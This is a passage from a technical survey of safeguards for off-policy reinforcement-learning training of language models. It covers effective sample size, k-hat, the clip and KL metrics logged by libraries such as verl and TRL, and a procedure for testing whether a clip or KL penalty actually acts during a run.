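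Fakoor and colleagues tested P3O on Qwen3-8B-Base with 8-bit floating-point (FP8) sampling and 16-bit training, using fresh responses of up to 16,384 tokens. P3O and GRPO had almost the same training reward at step 16 (0.550 and 0.542). GRPO then fell below its starting reward by step 22 and below 0.1 by step 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 until the comparison ended at step 35.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, part I | AMC 2024 |
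|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| GRPO, step 15 | 15.4% | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, step 30 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| P3O, step 15 | 15.8% | 23.8% | 47.8% |
| P3O, step 30 | 17.3% | 25.4% | 52.9% |

These are single runs, and the learning rate was still rising when they ended, so P3O might have failed later. GRPO had a clip range of 0.6 to 1.4, measured from the rollout policy, but no other correction for the mismatch. Fakoor and colleagues did not test a fixed cap or the KL penalty alone in this setup, so although P3O survived longer than GRPO with a wide clip, the experiment can't show whether adjusting to each batch's ESS was the reason. When they repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, neither method collapsed and GRPO's final reward was slightly higher.

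A separate test with samples up to ten versions old comes closer to isolating the adjustment's effect. With one optimizer step per batch, the GRPO variant was equivalent to importance weighting with a fixed cap of 5. That variant led midway through training, but P3O finished with a higher reward (0.607 compared with 0.510).

P3O's main practical advantage may be that it needs no clip range. On a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO's final reward was 0.196, 0.467 or 0.514 depending on the clip range, and P3O's was 0.510 without tuning.

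The ESS also depends on how the program divides the batch. In the FP8 runs, each value of e came from only five responses, and grouping the same responses differently would have changed the cap and the penalty.

### Sending new weights to the sampler

Li and colleagues use ESS to decide when the inference engine needs new weights. Their method, DLC, computes it from the policy lag alone, leaving out the numerical discrepancy that new weights can't fix:

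1. Run the trainer at the sampler's old weights to get each token's lag ratio.
2. Divide 1 by the average squared ratio to get the ESS fraction.
3. Take the optimizer step.
4. If the fraction was below one half, copy the trainer's weights to the sampler, which sets the lag back to zero.

The formula in step 2 assumes that the ratios average 1. If every ratio were 0.5, the formula would give an impossible fraction of 4, so a result well above 1 is a sign that the batch has missed something important.

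The table gives averages over three runs of Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 33.4% of the test puzzles before training.

| Method | Weight copies in 40 steps | Deviation | Accuracy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 40 | 1.0 | 57.6% | 50 |
| Capped importance weights | 0 | 115 | 0.5% | 53 |
| The same with the ESS rule | 3.7 | 2.6 | 36.6% | 53 |
| DLC with the ESS rule | 1 | 0.6 | 51.9% | 113 |

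The ESS rule greatly improved training with capped weights, although one of those three runs still collapsed. In single runs on Qwen3-8B, the rule made little difference, with accuracy at 50.4% with it and 51.0% without it.

The rule was not needed to save time in these experiments, because copying the weights took at most 1.5 seconds and training on fresh samples was faster and more accurate than DLC. The rule would be more valuable in a system where updating the sampler interrupts long responses. Li and colleagues tried a version for continuous updates that regenerates a response when its own ESS fraction falls below one half. It replaced 68 responses in 40 steps, about 0.3% of the total, and final accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 55.9% without it.

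The two DLC runs that collapsed without new weights also showed that KL measured on the starting model's text can miss a collapse. Both runs ended up writing very short answers, yet the KL that Li and colleagues measured this way stayed at the noise floor, because the damage appeared in text that the starting model would rarely write. On the trained models' own responses, about 90% of the KL divergence from the starting model came from tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 0.001, up from at most 14% before the collapses.

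With the ESS rule, all three DLC runs copied the weights once and none collapsed. ESS may have detected a change that the KL measurement did not. But ESS also uses only text from the sampler, so it could fail to detect a change confined to text the sampler never produces.

### Limiting the second moment

When the ratios average 1, an ESS fraction of one half means that their second moment, the average squared ratio, is 2. M2PO limits the second moment directly by dropping tokens from the update until the rest satisfy a threshold of 0.04. Huang and colleagues call the quantity being limited a proxy. The threshold would make sense for the average squared log-ratio, where 0.04 corresponds to typical changes of about 20%, but not for the average squared ratio, which is at least 1 whenever the ratios average 1. For normally distributed log-ratios, the ESS fraction would then be about 0.96, so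 M2PO's limit would be much stricter than DLC's.

Dropping tokens improves the statistic without bringing the policy closer to its samples, and the rule has to drop more tokens as the lag grows. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics, with samples up to 12 versions old, the share of tokens that M2PO kept became erratic and sometimes fell almost to zero as the KL divergence spiked and accuracy dropped.

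Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, had much better results. They generated a large set of responses with the model frozen, then trained on that set for 1,024 updates before generating another.

| Experiment | Sampler | M2PO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | frozen for 40 updates | 0% | 51.0% with capped weights |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | up to 4 versions old | 23.8% | 52.9% with capped weights |
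| Tian and colleagues, average of five models | frozen for 1,024 updates | 42.8% | 43.2% for GRPO with a new set every 4 updates |

Huang and colleagues suspect that M2PO works better when all samples come from a single old policy than when their ages vary. Tian and colleagues' results fit this, but Li and colleagues' first experiment does not, because its sampler was also frozen. That experiment used plain gradient descent, which may have made each update much larger. Reporting practices may also matter, because Tian and colleagues tested each model every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test problems. A late collapse would therefore not appear in their table.

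### Small ratios in low-scoring responses

Tian and colleagues examined a different warning sign, the average probability ratio of tokens with negative advantages. At a staleness of 1,024 updates, GRPO's usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed a growing share of tokens and limited learning. A wider range of 0 to 5 restored fast early progress, but training later collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio dropped sharply as training repeatedly lowered the probability of the same low-scoring responses. In stable runs, it stayed close to 1.

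ESS is a poor detector of this problem because it depends mainly on large ratios. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 0.00001 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the token ESS fraction is still 99.9%.

To find out which updates caused the damage, Tian and colleagues marked every token with a negative advantage and a ratio below a small threshold, such as 0.0001. Training still collapsed when they dropped only the marked tokens, but not when they kept those and dropped the unmarked tokens that came after the first marked one.

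This is probably because later tokens follow text the current policy would almost never write. Suppose a marked token has a ratio of 0.00001 and the next token has a ratio of 0.9. The second token's weight should also include the marked token's ratio, which would make it about 0.000009, but GRPO gives it 0.9. Qi and colleagues had stabilized training by dropping only the individual tokens whose probability had fallen most. Their samples were at most a few updates old, so the text before each token was probably still likely under the current policy.

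The resulting method, Mu-GRPO, uses the wide clip range and drops any low-scoring response that contains a marked token. It averaged 43.5% across the five models, compared with 43.2% for standard GRPO and 37.4% for GRPO with the usual clip range at the same staleness. It also cut training time by about a third. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 48.2%, below standard GRPO's 50.3%. The experiments that identified the harmful tokens used one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the threshold may need adjusting for others.

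### Pareto tails as a target

Pareto k-hat describes how quickly larger weights become rarer, so it complements ESS. Cho and Xu (2026) used the idea behind k-hat to design a policy update in *Ordered Policy Optimization* (OPO). OPO sorts the ratios in each minibatch, selects the most extreme ones in the direction their advantages favor, and gives each a target from a generalized Pareto distribution with k fixed at 0.33.

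Suppose a minibatch has 1,000 samples with positive advantages. The method treats the 94 largest ratios as the tail. If the tail begins at 1.25, the targets rise from just above 1.25 for the smallest of these ratios to about 2.65 for the largest. The other samples have a target of 1.2. The objective for a sample with advantage A and target distance ε from 1 is

r × A − |A| × (r − 1)² / (2ε)

For a positive advantage, this objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε and pulls larger ratios back toward that value, whereas PPO's clipped objective is flat above 1 + ε.

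OPO therefore allows large ratios if they are rare enough. Cho and Xu justify this with a simple control problem in which most ratios were outside 0.8 to 1.2 but the weighted estimate still had finite variance. Starting the tail targets from the batch's own cutoff may be a weakness, because the cutoff rises if many ratios grow together, which loosens the limits on the largest ratios.

OPO was among the strongest methods tested on six simulated robot tasks and was competitive on Atari games. Cho and Xu also trained with target k-hat values of 0.33, 0.49 and 0.70, and the measured k-hat broadly followed the target. This shows that an objective can influence k-hat, but they did not test whether a rising k-hat predicts a collapse. The language-model experiments with VCPO, P3O and DLC relied on ESS, so they don't provide that evidence either.

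A test with whole-response weights would need large batches. The k-hat estimate would depend on only 12 weights with 64 responses, as in Huang and colleagues' grade-school experiments, and on 67 with the 512 responses in their larger runs.

### A perfect reading from the wrong probabilities

If a trainer recomputes the old probabilities and takes one step per batch, every ratio is 1, so the ESS stays perfect throughout the run however old the samples are. VCPO, P3O and DLC avoid this by comparing the current policy's probabilities with those the sampler recorded or those the trainer computes using the sampler's weights.

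The recorded probabilities can also differ from the ones used for sampling. Fakoor and colleagues generated responses at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. Lower temperatures make a sampler favor likely tokens more strongly, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The inference engine recorded probabilities before applying the temperature, so neither the ratios nor ESS reflected its effect.

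Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.6, the sampler draws them with probabilities of about 0.975 and 0.025. The correct ratios are 0.92 and 4.0, and the true ESS fraction is 0.81. The program would calculate ratios of 1 and an ESS fraction of 1 from the recorded probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

With a 4-billion-parameter model at this temperature, P3O and GRPO both reached their highest reward at step 13 and then collapsed. P3O's cap and penalty respond only to differences between the recorded and current probabilities, so they could not correct for the temperature.

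## December 2026: how to test whether a safeguard is active in a run

A program's log can be hard to interpret even when the program uses the right probabilities, because training libraries give the same name to different quantities. The first step in testing a safeguard is therefore to find out what the log measures.

### What the libraries log

Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* counts a token as clipped only if it lost its gradient, as verl does, so the two clip fractions are comparable in ordinary use. They differ if a run adds the second cutoff for tokens with negative advantages and very high ratios. Hugging Face's clip fraction leaves out the tokens that this cutoff affects, while verl reports them separately as `pg_clipfrac_lower`. In verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers image models, `pg_clipfrac_lower` is instead the share of ratios below the clip range. Hugging Face also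 logs `completions/clipped_ratio`, which is the share of responses that reached the length limit and is unrelated to probability ratios.

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, uses the looser count, which includes every ratio outside the range.

A logged clip fraction of zero may only mean that the metric doesn't apply. verl always logs zero for SAPO, which replaces the clip with a gradual reduction. verl's DPPO modes reuse the clip-range setting as a divergence threshold, and their clip fraction can include tokens with zero advantage, whose gradient was already zero. These modes measure divergence from whichever old probabilities the trainer supplies, so they match the version that Qi and colleagues found stable only if those probabilities come from the rollout policy.

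KL metrics are just as easy to confuse. verl's `ppo_kl` compares the old policy with the current one. In Hugging Face's trainer and in swift, `kl` compares the current policy with the reference model and is logged only when the KL penalty is on. Hugging Face turns the penalty off by default, so a default run logs no KL divergence. verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) and swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* describe another `kl`, from the rollout policy to the trainer's policy. verl calculates this one with the old probabilities, so the metric leaves out any change to the policy during the batch.

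OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists KL among its training metrics but no clip fraction or ESS.

| Library | Clip fraction | Policies in the KL | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | tokens that lost their gradient | old and current; rollout and old | after capping the weights |
| Hugging Face | tokens that lost their gradient | current and reference, if the penalty is on | not listed |
| swift | tokens clipped, with no mention of the advantage's sign | current and reference, if the penalty is on; rollout and trainer | formula given, order of capping not specified |
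| OpenRLHF | not listed | current and reference in the penalty | not listed |

TorchRL calculates ESS before clipping. verl caps the weights first, by default at 2, and then calculates both ESS and the average weight. For token weights, the logged maximum also comes after the cap, so it can never exceed 2. But the share of weights above the cap uses the raw values, and the other metrics contain enough information to recover the rest:

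average raw weight = 1 + `k3_kl` − `kl`

raw ESS fraction = (average raw weight)² / (1 + `chi2_token`)

The first formula works because, for a weight w, `k3_kl` is the average of w − 1 − log w and `kl` is the average of −log w. The second works because `chi2_token` is the average squared weight minus 1. swift defines these three metrics the same way.

The whole-response version, `chi2_seq`, is not comparable between the two libraries because verl multiplies a response's token ratios, while swift takes their geometric mean. If responses had 1,000 tokens with independent, normally distributed log-ratios of variance 0.001, `chi2_seq` would be about 1.72 in verl and −0.001 in swift. A true chi-square divergence can't be negative, but swift's value can be, because a geometric mean of ratios doesn't average 1.

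Settings can show before training starts that a safeguard will be inactive. OpenRLHF recommends a training batch as large as the whole set of generated responses, and its main example generates eight responses to each of 128 prompts and trains on all 1,024 in one batch. With one pass through the data, each batch gets only one update, so the default clip range of 0.2 has no effect. The example's KL coefficient is 0.00001, so the penalty on a token with an advantage of 1 would balance the reward only at a log-ratio of 100,000. The run may still be stable, since it also filters out tokens on which the two engines disagree and uses a learning rate of 0.0000005.

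### A test procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of methods from the experiments described so far, not an established protocol.

1. Compute the gradient of one batch with the safeguard and without it.
2. Compute the batch's probabilities again after the update, to measure the step.
3. Split the clipped samples by side of the range, sign of the advantage, and token probability or denoising step.
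4. Compare the current policy with the rollout policy, the batch-start policy and the reference model.
5. Read the average raw weight, ESS and k-hat together.
6. Enlarge a test update and check that the safeguard responds.

### Comparing gradients and measuring the step

The gradient comparison removes only the clip or penalty and keeps the weights and random settings fixed. If the two gradients are equal, the safeguard is inactive on that batch. When a run takes several updates per batch, the last one is the most informative, because the first always has ratios of 1. Some GPU routines give slightly different results each time, so it helps to compute the unchanged gradient twice to see how much it varies. If the penalty is part of the reward, removing it also means recalculating the advantages.

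A difference in gradients doesn't prove that a safeguard works. The k1 loss changes the gradient of every batch, but on fresh samples its effect averages to zero. Averaging the difference over many batches would show this. A small difference can matter if it always points the same way, as it may have in the random-reward runs where clipping one token in a thousand affected entropy. A correct KL penalty has no gradient at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical.

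The size of the step can be measured as KL divergence, estimated by averaging (r − 1) − log r over the batch, where r is a token's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Unlike the clip fraction, this estimate includes the last update on the batch and any effect of momentum. The largest individual values are also worth keeping. If the batch came from much older weights, a small set of fresh responses gives a better estimate.

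### Splitting the clip fraction

A single clip fraction can't show which updates the clip is blocking. The log should at least count high ratios with positive advantages separately from low ratios with negative advantages. If one count is zero and the other is large, that suggests the ratios are shifted, though a large update can also cause this.

Tokens with a very high probability can't reach the upper edge of the range, while low-probability tokens can leave it after a tiny change in probability. Reporting the average change in probability for each group makes these cases easy to recognize.

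For image models, the split should be by denoising step. verl-omni already logs the two sides separately, but it defines them using only the ratio, so the definitions also need to include the sign of the advantage.

### Checking the policy and the weights

The inference engine can record the rollout probabilities, and the trainer often stores those from the start of the batch. Comparing the current policy with both shows how much of its gap from the sampling policy existed before the batch began. Hugging Face logs the average and largest difference in log-probability between the sampler and the trainer, which can reveal a gap even when every clipped ratio is 1. Thinking Machines' *PPO* uses the sampling policy's probability as the ratio's denominator, so the clip applies to the whole gap. The current policy must be compared separately with the reference model, using the original copy if training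 resets the reference.

None of these comparisons is reliable if the engine recorded the wrong probabilities. One check is to compare the average entropy of the recorded distribution with the average −log(recorded probability) of the sampled tokens over the same positions. They should agree, because the second estimates the first. In the earlier example with recorded probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, but if the tokens were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, the second average would be about 0.16.

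The three weight statistics should also be interpreted together. A low average with a high ESS suggests missing responses or capped weights, while an average near 1 with a low ESS means that a few samples dominate the estimate. A high ESS is probably too optimistic if k-hat is above its limit. All three should be computed from the weights in the training objective, before any cap. Standard errors should be based on the number of responses instead of tokens when tokens from the same response are strongly correlated.

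### Enlarging an update

A clip that affects few tokens may still work, since the updates may have been too small to trigger it. One way to check is to save the weights and optimizer state, double the learning rate, and train on the same batch with and without the clip, restoring the saved state before each trial and again at the end. A working clip should affect more tokens than it did at the original learning rate and keep the KL divergence smaller than in the unclipped trial. If doubling the rate changes little, the test can be repeated with larger multiples.

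With one update per batch, the clip won't activate at any learning rate. The same method works for a KL penalty, but one oversized step may not be enough, because the penalty pulls the policy back on later steps.

Repeating the trial on a stored batch from much older weights tests whether the clip accounts for stale data, which a larger step does not test. If the clip fraction barely changes while the distance from the rollout policy grows, the clip is using the wrong reference policy. This is harmless in a system that always trains on fresh samples, but it becomes a fault if someone later makes generation asynchronous.

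### Costs, thresholds and false alarms

Computing probabilities alone takes roughly a third as long as computing both probabilities and gradients. If training takes 30% of a run's time, measuring at every step would add about 10% to the run's time, and measuring at every twentieth step would add about 0.5%.

| Test | Extra cost | Where a threshold can come from | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
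| Gradient comparison | one or two extra gradients per tested batch | variation between repeated, identical calculations | small updates that need no clipping |
| Step measurement | one pass without gradients | KL of 0.01 to 0.02, from robot tasks | fast but harmless learning early in training |
| Split clip fraction | almost none | probability below 0.1 for rare tokens, from Qi and colleagues' test | groups with few tokens |
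| Comparison of policies | one pass through the reference, plus memory to hold it | a stable run with fresh samples on the same software | ordinary rounding differences |
| Weight statistics | almost none once the probabilities exist | ESS of one half, from Li and colleagues' puzzle runs; k-hat limits from Bayesian statistics | low response ESS in long answers |
| Enlarged update | two training passes and a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state | the same update without the safeguard | a single-update run whose steps are already small |

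Values from a stable run with the same model, task and software are probably a better guide than these thresholds, none of which is a general limit for language models.

The right clip range depends on how a program defines the ratio. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.0003 and 0.0004 for GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. Those values would be extremely strict for individual token ratios, and 0.2 would be very loose for GSPO.

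### Four runs with almost no clipping

Suppose four runs all log a clip fraction below 0.1% on the last update of a batch. Three of them train language models with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2:

- The healthy run takes four small updates on each batch of fresh samples.
- The fixed-ratio run takes one larger update per batch, so every ratio is 1 when the trainer computes the loss.
- The stale run has the same code and settings as the healthy one, but its samples come from much older weights. It measures ratios from the start of the batch.

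The shifted run trains an image model with ten denoising steps and 65,536 latent values. It averages the log-probabilities of the latent values instead of adding them, and its clip range is 0.9999 to 1.0001.

All log-ratios are normally distributed. Their standard deviation is 0.06 over the healthy run's batch, 0.2 over the fixed-ratio run's update, and 0.9 between the stale run's sampler and trainer. In the shifted run, the last denoising step has a KL divergence of 2, and the table's readings for that run are for this step, except where the clip fraction covers all ten steps. The readings from the third row on use probabilities computed after the update.

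| Reading | Healthy | Fixed-ratio | Stale | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged clip fraction | 0.06% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.06% over all steps |
| Gradient without the clip | nearly the same | identical | nearly the same | nearly the same |
| KL from the batch start | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Ratios outside the range, from the batch start | 0.1% | 31% | 0.1% | 1.1%, nearly all below |
| KL from the rollout policy | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 2 |
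| Average raw weight | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99997 |
| Raw ESS fraction | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 1.000 |
| Clip fraction with a doubled step | 5% | 0% | 5% | 32%, nearly all below |

The step measurement identifies the fixed-ratio run, because its policy moved about ten times as far in KL divergence as the healthy run's. The gradient comparison shows that the clip is inactive in that run, but not whether this matters. If the run's single update had moved the policy as little as the healthy run's four updates combined, even a working clip would have changed almost nothing.

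Only the effective sample size (ESS) and the comparison with the rollout policy distinguish the stale run from the healthy one, and capping the importance weights could still hide the problem. With a cap of 2, the stale run's ESS fraction would be 0.67 instead of 0.44, so an alarm set to go off below 0.5 would stay silent. The average capped weight would fall to 0.85, but a developer might attribute that entirely to the cap.

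Checking the shifted run requires either the split by side and denoising step or the exact KL divergence computed from the means. As in the earlier image example, rounding would hide the low average ratio, and averaging the log-probabilities makes the effective sample size (ESS) look perfect. Summing them instead would give an ESS fraction of about 0.02.

K-hat would add little in this example because the log-ratios are normal by construction. It is more useful when a few tokens have much larger ratios than the rest. A whole-response ESS could falsely indicate that the per-token clip has failed. If responses had 1,000 tokens with independent changes, this ESS would be only 0.03 even in the healthy run.

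### Small steps toward a bad reward

A run can pass every test and still over-optimize its reward through many small updates. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the policy moves. If ten batches each moved the healthy run's policy equally far in the same direction, each batch would look safe on its own, but the KL divergence from the starting point would be about 0.18, a hundred times that of one batch.

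Detecting when reward rises but quality falls requires a measure of quality that the training reward does not include, such as human ratings or a separate accuracy test, on held-out prompts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma suggests first checking the model's behavior and each component of the reward.

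The held-out test also has to be large enough. Verma reports that the ranking of results on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 independent examples and 2 with 500. Scheduling these tests by KL divergence from the original model, as well as by step count, would make them more frequent when the policy is changing quickly.
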